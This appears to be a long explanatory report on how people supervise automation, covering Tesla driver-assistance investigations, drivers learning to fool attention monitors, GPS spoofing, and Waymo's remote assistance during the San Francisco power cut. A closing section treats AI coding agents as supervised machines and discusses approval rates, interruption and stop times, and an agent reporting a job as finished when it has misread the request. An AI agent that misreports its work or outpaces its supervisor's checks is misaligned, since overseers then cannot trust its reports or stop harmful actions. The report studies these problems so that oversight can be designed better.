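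Drivers and cars differ as well. Someone who buys an expensive new car may be older and more cautious than the average driver. The car also probably has better brakes, headlights and automatic emergency braking than the older cars in a national average. A fair comparison would use the same model with and without the system, driven by similar people on similar roads. Researchers can also compare crash rates on roads where the system does not work. If equipped cars crash less there too, something other than the system probably explains at least part of the difference.

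Carmakers' crash figures are hard to compare because each company may count different events. One may count airbag deployments, while another counts police reports or insurance claims. Companies must also decide how recently the system has to have been on for a crash to count as assisted. Tesla has counted a crash as an Autopilot crash if the system was active within five seconds of impact, whereas the US regulator's reporting order uses 30 seconds. A crash ten seconds after the driver takes over would therefore count as assisted under the regulator's rule but not under Tesla's.

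IIHS has found safety benefits from Level 1 systems. The evidence for Level 2 is weaker. In 2024 IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, which analyses insurance claims, examined partial automation in Nissan and BMW cars and found no convincing evidence that it prevented crashes. This finding does not show that partial automation causes crashes. Any benefit or harm may be too small to separate from the effect of emergency braking and other safety features on the same cars. Drivers may also benefit from steadier steering but lose some of that benefit by paying less attention.

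### What US investigations have found

Crash investigations can show what went wrong even when nobody knows how many miles were driven without a crash. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024, after sorting 467 crashes into three groups. In 211, the front of the car hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions. In the other 111, the car left the road after the driver had unintentionally switched off the automatic steering.

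The 211 collisions suggest that inattentive supervision contributes to real crashes, and the 111 departures suggest that confusion about which functions are switched on may also contribute. Because NHTSA started with crashes, its numbers do not show how often supervision worked.

In 2023, Tesla recalled two million vehicles to strengthen Autopilot's checks on drivers' attention. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which works on city streets as well as motorways. The investigation covers 2.88 million cars. According to ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026), there were 58 incidents in which cars reportedly broke traffic laws while using the system. These led to more than a dozen crashes and fires and nearly two dozen injuries.

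The Straits Times' *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home* (2026) reports that in March 2026 NHTSA escalated a separate investigation, covering 3.2 million cars, into whether the system may fail to detect hazards or warn drivers in poor visibility. This matters for supervision because a driver who relies on a warning may get it too late or not at all. The two groups of cars overlap, and an investigation does not establish that they are defective.

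NHTSA also examines individual crashes. By June 2026 it had opened 46 special investigations of crashes involving Teslas suspected of using driver assistance, including one in Texas in which the car hit a house and killed a woman inside. The driver said the system was engaged, while a Tesla executive said the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator. Both statements could be true, so it is hard to decide whether to count the crash as assisted or manual.

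### Six ways to keep drivers engaged

Cabrall and colleagues, in *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation*, sorted possible remedies into six areas and counted how often influential studies of automation, in driving and other fields, had recommended each area. A study could recommend more than one.

| Approach | Example for a car | Share of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the supervisory role | Let the person drive, or build a car that needs no supervisor | Under about 5% |
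| Reduce the role objectively | Limit how long or where the automation works | About 50% |
| Change how the role feels | Share the steering so that the person still feels they are driving | Under about 20% |
| Shape behaviour | Train and select drivers, or reward attention | About 50% |
| Support the driver's thinking | Show what the car has detected and what it will do | About 70% or more |
| Use the surroundings | Adapt the driver's task to the road and traffic | About 70% or more |

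The percentages measure how often researchers recommended a remedy, not how well it worked. The percentage for avoiding the supervisory role may be low partly because people who study supervisors usually start with a system that has one. Yet avoiding the role is the only approach that removes the need to keep watching for rare failures. Banks and colleagues argue that the person should either drive or have no driving duties at all.

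Their proposal would give up the convenience of Level 2, but the IIHS results suggest that it might not reduce safety much if cars kept emergency braking and other warnings. The other remedies are more compatible with cars already on the road, but the test-track crashes show that explanation alone is hard to rely on. Drivers who had learned the system's limits in a classroom still expected it to stop.

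### Monitoring the driver

A car can also check whether its supervisor is paying attention. When Cabrall and colleagues surveyed manufacturers in 2018, most inferred attention from the steering wheel or the car's position in its lane. Only General Motors used a camera facing the driver. Tesla's cars beeped 15 seconds after the first warning message and began to slow down after 30 seconds, by which time a car could have travelled more than 900 metres at motorway speed.

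Steering-wheel sensors measure force on the wheel, which is only loosely related to attention. A driver can hold the wheel while daydreaming, or watch the road closely without applying enough force to register. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one Autopilot user describes accidentally switching the system off while trying to prove that their hands were on the wheel. Another forgot to nudge the wheel during a phone call, and the car beeped and then made them take over. Some drivers also deliberately defeat these checks.

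Cameras measure gaze more directly, but a car also has to respond well to what the camera detects. In 2024 IIHS rated the safeguards on 14 partial automation systems, including how they monitored the driver's eyes and hands and how quickly their alerts escalated. It rated one system acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. The tests check whether a car reacts to an inattentive driver, but they don't measure whether the reaction prevents crashes. To find that out, researchers would need to compare similar cars with and without monitoring over many millions of miles.

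A camera could instead support a design in which the person drives and the computer steps in only when the person is distracted. The computer then does the continuous watching, which suits it better, and the driver stays in practice. But the computer must recognise distraction reliably. If it mistakes a look over the shoulder for inattention, it could take control from a driver who has just seen a hazard that its sensors missed.

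## Tampering: defeated monitors, silenced alarms, needless overrides and false signals

Driver monitoring adds a check on the supervisor that the standard diagram of supervisory control lacks, but the supervisor can try to evade it. In the diagram, sensors measure what is there, displays show it, and the person keeps watching and steps in only when needed. People can change any of these parts, sometimes without quite meaning to.

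| Form of tampering | Where it happens | Example with a survey drone |
|---|---|---|
| Evading a check | The check on the supervisor | The operator taps "still watching" without looking at the map |
| Silencing or ignoring an alarm | Display | The operator mutes a motor warning after a week of false ones |
| Overriding needlessly | Command | The operator keeps redrawing a route that was fine |
| Falsifying a signal | Sensor | An outsider transmits a false position to the drone |

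### Learning what the monitor wants

In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people new to partial automation as they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Autopilot checked only for force on the steering wheel or use of certain controls. If it detected neither, it showed a silent reminder, then added tones, and finally slowed the car and locked the driver out of automatic steering for the rest of the trip. The drivers covered 12,161 miles on Autopilot and set off 3,858 reminders, about one every three miles.

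Between the first week and the fourth, the estimated rate of reminders that stopped at the silent stage rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while the rate of those that escalated fell from 4.2 to 1.5. Drivers had learned how long they could keep their hands off the wheel and how to respond in time to prevent escalation. In the seconds around the silent reminders, the share of time with both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. Counting only the escalations would therefore have led to the false conclusion that drivers were becoming more attentive.

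But the drivers weren't always at fault. In about half of the silent reminders with usable video, the driver already had a hand on the wheel, presumably without turning it enough to register. Across all reminders, the figure was 80 per cent in the first week and 43 per cent in the fourth. New drivers were therefore mostly learning to clear false reminders, which a nudge of the wheel would do whether or not they were watching the road. Even the 16 lockouts are weak evidence of misconduct. One driver accounted for 12 of them, and in eight of the nine with usable video, the driver's hands were on the wheel when the first reminder appeared.

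More insistent warnings may not be enough. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, studied 29 people who each drove a Volvo with partial automation for four weeks. Only the last nine had a version whose warnings turned red and pulsed as they escalated. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), those nine were doing something distracting for more than 30 per cent of the time the system was on. But the researchers had recruited these nine for their motorway mileage and stressed the system's benefits in training, so comparing them with the earlier drivers does not show that the new warnings failed.

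Some drivers buy a device to defeat the check that their hands are on the wheel. In June 2018, NHTSA (2018) sent a cease-and-desist letter to the company behind the Autopilot Buddy, marketed as a "Tesla autopilot nag reduction device". The agency regulates such accessories as motor vehicle equipment, so it can act against sellers, but this does little about drivers who improvise their own.

Cabin cameras have not ended the problem. *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026), a press release from US congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi's office, cites an NBC News investigation that found 43 videos of people apparently asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them posted in 2026. Some drivers told NBC that they had evaded the cabin camera. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports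 that Tesla and the regulators did not immediately respond, and that Tesla has said its systems require "fully attentive" drivers. The videos are poor evidence of how common sleeping is, because people post startling clips, some may be staged, and nobody knows how many hours of ordinary supervision to compare them with.

Krishnamoorthi also objected to the message "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD", which Tesla reportedly showed to drivers. FSD is Full Self-Driving (Supervised), so the message encourages a drowsy driver to take on a job that is mostly watching. The vigilance experiments are a good reason to worry about this. A drowsy driver who is going to continue anyway may be safer in a car that holds its lane, but the better advice is to stop and rest.

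### When ignoring an alarm is reasonable

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named three ways people can make automation go wrong. Misuse is relying on automation too much, disuse is using it too little, and abuse is automating a job without due regard for the effect on the people who do it. Designers and managers commit abuse in this sense, and it can lead operators into misuse or disuse. Misuse need not be deliberate. A driver who dozes off because the car has behaved well for months is misusing it just as much as one who buys a device to defeat the driver monitor.

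Disuse has many causes. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, mention paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the controllers' potential benefit. Parasuraman and Riley blame the disuse of alarms on false alarms, which designers cause by setting the threshold without accounting for how rare the fault is.

In the earlier example of a motor alarm, only 9 per cent of alarms were genuine. If landing to inspect a motor costs £50 in lost work, and ignoring a real fault costs a £2,000 drone, then landing saves 0.09 × £2,000 = £180 on average, so the operator should land at every alarm. If better motors make faults ten times rarer while the alarm stays the same, only about 1 per cent of alarms are genuine. Landing then saves only about £20 on average, less than the £50 it costs, so the better motors have made disuse (ignoring the alarm and flying on) the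 right policy.

Muting the alarm differs from ignoring individual alarms because the operator can no longer choose to check some of them. If the operator could confirm a fault by looking at the motor's temperature, at a cost of £1 in time, every alarm would still be worth checking.

People do not seem to do this calculation. James Bliss and colleagues reported in 1995 that, for most people in their experiment, the share of alarms they responded to roughly matched the share that were genuine. That is a poor strategy when all the alarms look alike, because if one is worth responding to, they all are.

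Organisations silence alarms too. After the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in 2010, killing 11 people, its chief electronics technician, Mike Williams, testified that managers had stopped the general alarm from sounding automatically because they did not want false alarms waking people at three in the morning. Transocean, the rig's owner, defended the setting as accepted maritime practice. The crew could still sound the alarm by hand, but this gave a person a job that the automation had been doing, at the moment when that person would be busiest.

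### Adjusting what was working

An operator can also interfere by giving too many commands. In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart had people supervise a network of different unmanned vehicles that shared out tasks among themselves. The software prompted the operator at set intervals to consider a new plan. Maere, Clare and Cummings, in *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, summarise the finding that more frequent prompts increased workload and worsened the performance of the whole system. Workload rose because the operator had to judge each new plan. If that takes 20 seconds, a prompt every 40 seconds takes up half of the operator's time.

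Because the software set the pace, this result shows the harm of frequent replanning more than any fault in the operators. But poor performance was also associated with disagreement between operators and the software over when to consider a new plan. Cummings and her colleagues concluded that operators who ignored the prompts and replanned rapidly on their own added to their workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity. Some may have replanned so often because the mission was already going badly. Maere and colleagues then let operators adjust the rate of prompts, which is a sensible remedy only if people can judge how much replanning they can handle.

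The National Transportation Safety Board's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) gives preliminary findings on a crash in Texas in June 2026. The driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on a residential street with a 30 mph limit, then overrode it with a single command by pressing the accelerator to 100 per cent. The street ended at a junction where through traffic had to turn right, but the car went straight on and hit a house at more than 70 mph, killing a woman inside. It was daylight, and the road was dry.

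The data show what the driver's foot did, but not why. According to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*, the driver told police that he had passed out, while investigators found searches on his phone such as "Tesla FSD too timid". The searches are consistent with a deliberate override by someone impatient with the software, but he may have lost consciousness with his foot on the pedal, in which case the override was unintentional. Prosecutors have charged him with manslaughter, and the victim's family is suing both him and Tesla.

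Fortune (2026) reported that the finding suggested the software was not to blame. The Next Web incorrectly wrote that the NTSB had held the driver responsible. As of the July report, the NTSB had not determined the probable cause, which could still include a design that lets a pedal command full power towards a house.

### Overrides that prevented an accident

The right to override is the reason for having a supervisor, so the harm from bad overrides has to be weighed against the accidents that good ones prevent. Good overrides are harder to count because nobody investigates when a driver brakes in time and avoids a crash.

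Google's 2015 report on its test cars is a partial exception. Besides the 272 failures described earlier, it listed 69 occasions when test drivers took control for safety without a prompt from the car. Google replayed these events in simulation and found 13 in which the car would have hit something, in a couple of cases only a traffic cone. Most of the takeovers therefore looked unnecessary afterwards, but the drivers could not have known which ones were unnecessary at the time. A rule that discouraged unnecessary takeovers would probably have prevented some necessary ones too.

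In November 2014, ice froze two of the three sensors that measure a Lufthansa Airbus's angle to the oncoming air. The two frozen sensors gave matching readings, so the flight computers rejected the third, which was correct, and put the nose down to prevent a stall when none was imminent. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the pilots stopped the descent by holding the stick back. After exchanging messages with technicians on the ground, they switched off part of the air data system, which disabled the faulty protection, and flew on to Munich. If the designers had made that protection impossible to switch off, the pilots would have had to counteract it for the rest of the flight.

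### False positions

An outsider can deliberately cause an error similar to the one caused by ice. Satellite positioning signals are weak by the time they reach the ground, and a false signal can mislead a receiver. The inner loop then steers the drone accurately by a false position, while the operator in the outer loop sees a dot moving along the planned row as usual.

In 2013, Todd Humphreys and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin sent false GPS signals to a large yacht in the Mediterranean, with the owner's permission. No alarm sounded. The chart falsely showed the yacht drifting off course, so the crew corrected its heading and steered it off its intended line. The crew were attentive and did what the display called for, so better vigilance alone would not have helped.

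A supervisor can detect a false position only by comparing it with something independent of the signal that produced it. Haibei Zhu, Cummings and colleagues at Duke University tested this with simulated drones, some of which reported false positions. Participants could compare a drone's camera view with the map at the drone's reported position. People can detect false positions this way, but not reliably, and the method should work better over a town than over a wheat field.

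The comparison also takes time. If each one takes 20 seconds, checking five drones every five minutes takes a third of an operator's time. A drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 4.5 kilometres between checks. Software that flags suspicious positions would save most of that effort, but attacks are rare, so most of its warnings would probably be false.

### Which remedy for which problem

Improving alarms is the easiest first step, and it helps reduce evasion as well as disuse. A monitor that measured attention more accurately would give attentive drivers less reason to learn how to fool it. Designers can also make warnings quick to verify, for instance by showing the motor's temperature beside an overheating warning.

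Checks that are harder to evade are worth having where a lapse can kill within seconds. Mueller and colleagues are somewhat encouraged by how fast their drivers adapted, since people who learn the limits of a weak safeguard should also learn those of a strong one. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, but most came from one driver, so the drop is weak evidence about drivers in general.

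Limits on override are the most dangerous remedy to get wrong. Some cars already cut power when a driver floors the accelerator from a standstill in front of an obstacle. That seems safe when the obstacle is a wall, but a driver stuck on a railway crossing may need full power, and a limit that relies on a faulty sensor would block the override when the supervisor is right.

Designers can instead make small interventions easier. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports a survey of drivers, some of whose cars allowed minor steering corrections without switching the automation off. The survey asked whether they would drive hands-free in situations that would unnerve most people. Drivers whose cars allowed the corrections were 40 to 48 per cent less likely to answer yes. Stated intentions are weaker evidence than observed behaviour, and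 drivers who like to steer may choose such cars.

Independent sensing helps the supervisor's judgement most, because it can expose a false position, confirm or dismiss an alarm, and show whether an override is needed, though it can't help a supervisor who is asleep. The extra sensor must also not fail for the same reasons as the first, and the computer or the operator has to compare the two, which some of the pilots in the 747 simulator failed to do. A drone can get a separate estimate of its position from a camera or motion sensors, but a second receiver tuned to the same satellites may accept the same false signal.

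## Operating records: robotaxis, drone fleets and AI agents

Robotaxi companies log their vehicles' requests for help. In ordinary service, many vehicles sometimes need help at once, a situation that experimenters have to stage. Researchers could use the logs to study how supervision works with thousands of machines, a scale that none of the experiments reached. But the companies own the logs and largely decide which figures to publish.

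### Advice from a distance

A robotaxi carries passengers with nobody at the wheel. When its software cannot confidently resolve a situation, such as an unusual road closure, it sends a request to a remote assistance centre. A person there reviews the situation and answers a question or suggests a path. The inner control loop keeps running in the car, where the software checks the advice against sensor data and then follows, delays or rejects it.

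In remote driving, by contrast, a person directly controls the car's steering and brakes over the radio link, so delay matters more. The robotaxi company Waymo told US senator Edward Markey in a letter of 17 February 2026 that a signal takes a median of 150 milliseconds one way between a car and its US centres, and 250 milliseconds for its centres in the Philippines. At 65 miles an hour, a car covers about 7 metres in 250 milliseconds, and as much again while a command travels back. That delay is too long for someone steering through traffic, but it hardly matters when a person only suggests that a stationary car go round a parked van. The car then does its own steering and braking, which is why Ferrell and Sheridan wanted a computer at the far end of the link to the moon.

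Nearly all of the seven companies that Markey questioned say their staff cannot drive the vehicles. The main exception is Tesla, whose staff may take direct control as a last resort, starting at no more than 2 miles an hour and never exceeding 10. Waymo has a tool that can move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but says it has never used it outside training.

Waymo's staff respond to requests from the cars instead of watching them continuously. Each person answers one request, usually within seconds, then returns to a shared pool, and their next request may come from a different car. This spares them the long, quiet watches that produce the vigilance decrement. However, the software has to detect when it needs help, because a car that misjudges a situation with high confidence sends no request. The person who receives a request also starts without knowing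 what the car has been doing.

Every company told Senator Edward J. Markey that its software would ignore dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's report on the replies, cites a case that casts doubt on this. The National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car had relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The case shows that the software's check can fail, though not how often. A car that requests help because it is unsure what it is looking at may also have trouble judging the answer.

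### Cars, staff and requests

According to Waymo (2026), on 17 February about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that drove more than four million miles a week. That averages about 43 vehicles per person, which overstates how many cars each person serves because some cars are always parked or charging. It is also not a fan-out in the earlier sense, since nobody has a fixed set of cars. A shared pool of staff handles requests that arrive close together better than one person with a fixed set of cars does, because a car waits only when everyone qualified to answer is busy.

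Request rates are harder to find. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) gives a partial figure from state regulators' data. From July to September 2026, remote staff helped during 161,824 stops by Waymo's cars in California, about 4 for every 100 rides or 4.9 for every 1,000 miles. Hubbard does not say how long a stop had to last to count.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the workload. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, so four million miles a week comes to about 340 miles for each hour of work. At 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles, each person would help with one stop about every 36 minutes. The estimate applies a Californian rate from the summer to worldwide staffing from February. It also leaves out requests that did not involve a stop, so each person probably handles more requests than this. Even so, it suggests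 that the staff have plenty of time on an average day.

Waymo says in its letter that requests are answered in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the car resolves the vast majority of them before anyone replies. But a short average can include long waits. If 99 per cent of requests get an answer in 5 seconds and the other 1 per cent take ten minutes, the average is about 11 seconds.

*Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (Dimauro, 2026) puts the fleet at 4,000 vehicles in October, with a target of 20,000 by the end of 2027. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) notes that Waymo does not publish exact fleet sizes, so outsiders have to estimate the number of cars in each city. At February's ratio of staff to vehicles, 20,000 vehicles would need about 470 people on duty. To manage with 70, Waymo would have to cut the time staff spend on each vehicle by 85 per cent.

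Waymo expects some improvement of this kind and wrote in its letter that better software has already "materially reduced" requests per mile. Hubbard found the same rate of stops per mile in the second and third quarters of 2026. Two quarters are too few to contradict Waymo's longer trend, but they suggest that planners should not count on a steady fall.

### The San Francisco power cut

The fan-out formula assumes that machines need help at different times. A substation fire tested that assumption on 20 December 2025, when it cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights.

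Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop without human help, but the software sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm that it was safe to cross, and the car waited for the answer. This was management by consent, which Waymo had adopted as a precaution when its fleet was small. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog.

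Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission. The first lights failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest.

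Some of those stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so Waymo reasonably says that the total does not measure its effect on traffic. The cars were still stationary for at least 53 hours in total.

A simple calculation shows how a staff with time to spare can fall so far behind. Suppose that all 829 cars were out at once, that 70 people were on duty, as in February, and that each answer took one person 30 seconds. The staff could give 140 answers a minute and would keep up as long as each car asked no more than about once every six minutes. If each car met a junction it was unsure about after every two minutes of driving, it would wait nearly four minutes for each answer. The real staff also helped cars in other cities, and not all of them were trained for every kind of request.

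The waiting made matters worse because a robotaxi stopped at a junction obstructs traffic, whereas in the fan-out formula a waiting machine only loses time. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre at Stanford University, observed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff might then have had to free particular cars first, which is difficult in a system that treats each car's request as independent.

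The city's emergency dispatchers also had to queue on the phone. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that they called Waymo's hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One person was on the line for 53 minutes. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and a third was in the way at the substation fire. The city identified 42 incidents involving self-driving cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday.

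The city's records are also incomplete, because its staff were dealing with an emergency and did not write everything down. The agency admits that it is hard to separate the effects of the robotaxis from those of the power cut. But the city's records include events that Waymo did not know about. Waymo's filing mentions two cars that emergency crews moved by hand, while the city documented at least four.

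Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. The timing supports this view. Waymo had about five hours between the first traffic lights going dark and the surge in requests, and it kept carrying passengers for almost an hour after the surge began. Someone watching the whole fleet could have withdrawn cars from the area earlier, but a person answering a single request could not have known from it that this was necessary.

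### Fewer questions or fewer cars

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. A speaker quoted in Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026) similarly said that a car should sometimes proceed without a response from remote assistance. On the scale of ten levels, this moves the car from needing human consent towards acting alone. The change is sensible for dark traffic lights, which the cars mostly handled well, but it will not help with a disaster that raises different questions, such as an earthquake that leaves rubble in the road.

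Reducing the number of cars works whatever the cause. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey in its letter that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and will take robotaxis out of service, call in more staff or move requests to another centre if necessary. Taking cars out of service helps most when done early, because cars already stuck in a jam cannot leave.

Vehicles can also be designed to act safely when nobody answers a request for help. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, says that a lorry should then carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. City streets offer fewer places to do this. Even when someone does respond, the problem may take time to resolve. Axios reports that some Zoox cars got stuck in an area of Las Vegas blocked by police activity, and that freeing them took about ten minutes with remote help.

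### Who chooses the figures

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff help the cars. Waymo also treats its ratio of staff to vehicles as confidential, along with how often human advice changes a car's plan. But its letter gives the two numbers needed to work out a rough average ratio.

After the power cut, Waymo released figures in stages. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a hearing on 9 January, Waymo's representative cited trade secrets and declined to say how many cars had stalled. Three weeks later, the company volunteered the total. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo still would not say at a city hearing in March how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote staff it had for its fleet.

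Regulators have operating records that the public cannot see. CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* requires companies with more than 300 passenger trips in a quarter to report each incident in which a car stops when it should be moving. Waymo claims confidentiality for the details, so San Francisco cannot check where the stops happened or how long they lasted, the two things its emergency planners most want to know.

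The city is asking the state for stricter rules, so its figures need checking too. SFCTA wrote in its summary of the March hearing that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that is the number of stops. Only 829 vehicles were in the area, and some stopped more than once.

Companies are more willing to publish results for the car and its supervision combined. Waymo says in its letter that, over 127 million miles, its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers in the same areas. If the comparison is sound, this result matters more to the public than any staffing ratio, but it does not show how much the remote staff contribute or how the system performs on its worst day. The rate at which staff give wrong advice would be more useful for judging supervision. Waymo probably has this figure, because it says in the letter that it measures each person's "correctness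 and handling time".

### Drone deliveries and the US rules

CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that under current US rules, known as Part 107, most commercial drones need an individual waiver to fly beyond the sight of a pilot or a network of observers. US rules also limit how many drones one person may command, so the number per supervisor in a delivery service depends on what a regulator has approved as well as on what the supervisor can handle. The approved maximum does not show how many drones a supervisor usually has in the air or how many of them need attention.

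The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) plans to replace case-by-case permission for such flights with a general framework called Part 108. It published a proposal on 7 August 2025, and the law gave it 16 months to issue the final rule. A White House office began reviewing the rule on 10 July 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*) but had not finished by the 7 December deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

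One disputed part of the proposal would, in some circumstances, require a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position to give way to a drone. This would shift some of the work of avoiding collisions from the drone and its supervisor to a pilot, who may find a small drone very hard to see. The FAA reopened public comments on the issue in January 2026. A later report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits US agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

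San Francisco's experience is a warning for drone fleets, because a flying drone cannot wait indefinitely. If a sudden storm leaves 20 delivery drones each needing a 30-second decision from the same person, the last one waits nine and a half minutes for its turn. A drone with eight minutes of battery to spare must therefore be able to choose a landing place by itself.

### AI agents as supervised machines

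An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions as well as write text. Coding agents fit the supervisory-control diagram best.

| Part of the loop | Robotaxi with remote assistance | AI coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Remote assistant | Developer |
| Instruction | An answer or a suggested path | A written request |
| Computer | Driving software | Language model and the program that runs it |
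| Actuators | Steering, motor and brakes | Tools that edit files and run commands |
| Sensors | Cameras, radar and other detectors | Test results, error messages and file contents |
| Displays | A question, with a view of the scene | Logs, a list of changes and a written summary |
| Stopping it | Withdraw the car from service | Refuse an action or interrupt the work |

A developer can usually have the agent ask before it edits a file or runs a command, which is management by consent. The developer can instead approve actions automatically and interrupt if something looks wrong, which is close to management by exception.

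Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. New users approved every action automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (the work that follows one message from the user), compared with 5 per cent for new users. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as people interrupted it.

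The rise in interruptions suggests that experienced users had changed from checking each step to watching for trouble, rather than simply ceasing to pay attention. It could also reflect how corrections are counted. Someone who approves each step can refuse a bad one without interrupting, so under automatic approval some corrections that would have been refusals become interruptions. Experienced users may also give the agent harder work, and people who disliked the tool may have left before they became experienced. The data do not show how many errors people missed.

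A high approval rate is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users accepted 93 per cent of the agent's requests for permission. If one proposed action in 100 is harmful, a perfect supervisor would approve 99 per cent. A supervisor who paid no attention and refused 7 per cent at random would match the reported rate while approving about 93 per cent of the harmful actions. To test for automation bias, a researcher would need to know which actions were harmful. Anthropic, like Waymo, sells the system, holds the data and chose the measures.

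Review time also limits how many agents a developer can run. In the workflows drawn by developers in Park and colleagues' study, the waiting and reviewing stages correspond roughly to neglect time and interaction time. If an agent works for 20 minutes and its output takes 10 minutes to review, the formula gives 20 ÷ 10 + 1 = 3 agents per developer. As with drones, longer unattended work does not raise that number if review time grows in proportion. In that case, developers can run more agents only by making review faster or by reviewing less, which look the same to an outside observer.

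### Where the comparison with machines weakens

A drone's flight computer has a target height and can measure its error in metres. An instruction such as "Make the sign-up page easier to use" gives an AI agent no such target, so supervising this kind of work is more like managing staff than watching a gauge. The agent can close a loop around something measurable, such as whether the tests pass, and still miss what the developer wanted. The developer may also not know exactly what they wanted until they see the result.

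The displays also differ in where their information comes from. A drone's battery gauge can fail, but it does not depend on the flight computer's account of the flight. An agent's summary comes from the same model that did the work, so one misunderstanding can spoil both. An agent that has misread the request may report, with no apparent deception, that it has finished the job. The supervisor therefore needs evidence that the model did not write, such as the list of changed files or the results of tests that somebody else prepared. Comparing a drone's reported position with its camera view is the same kind of check, and both take time that the automation was supposed to save.

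Even with good evidence, a supervisor may not be able to act in time. A driver has seconds to react to a hazard, but an agent can delete a set of files before a person has finished reading the command. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) says that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, not counting the time someone needs to notice the problem and give the order. An agent running one command a second could run up to 35 more after the order, so any action that can't be undone has to be checked before the agent takes it.

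## Accident investigations and operators' own reports

After a serious accident, an official inquiry can obtain logs, recordings and testimony that outsiders do not normally see. Investigators can use these to trace, often second by second, what happened around the control loop while trained people did their real jobs. Six well-known cases went wrong at different points in the loop. One of them, the Patriot missile case, includes two separate shootdowns.

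| Case | Where the loop failed | What the supervisor could see | Time to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island reactor, 1979 | Display | A light suggesting that a valve had closed, among more than 100 alarms | Over two hours |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Reports from the displays to the captain | A radar track that was climbing, which the crew reported as descending | Under four minutes |
| Airliner near Cali, 1995 | Instruction | A map showing a turn to the east | A few minutes, then about 12 seconds after a ground warning |
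| Australian airspace, 1998 | Monitoring | Two aircraft due to meet at the same height | 90 minutes |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Identification | A symbol for an incoming missile | About one minute |
| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | Identification, then instruction | A false missile track | Perhaps 15 seconds |
| Uber test car, 2018 | Monitoring, and braking in the inner loop | The road ahead | Under six seconds |

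Lack of time cannot explain all of these cases. The reactor operators had more than two hours, and the Australian controllers knew about their problem an hour and a half in advance.

### A light that showed the command

On 28 March 1979, a pump failure at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open. The control room had a light for this valve, but the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close. In terms of the loop diagram, the light displayed the command to the actuator, but the operators needed a sensor's measurement of the valve's position.

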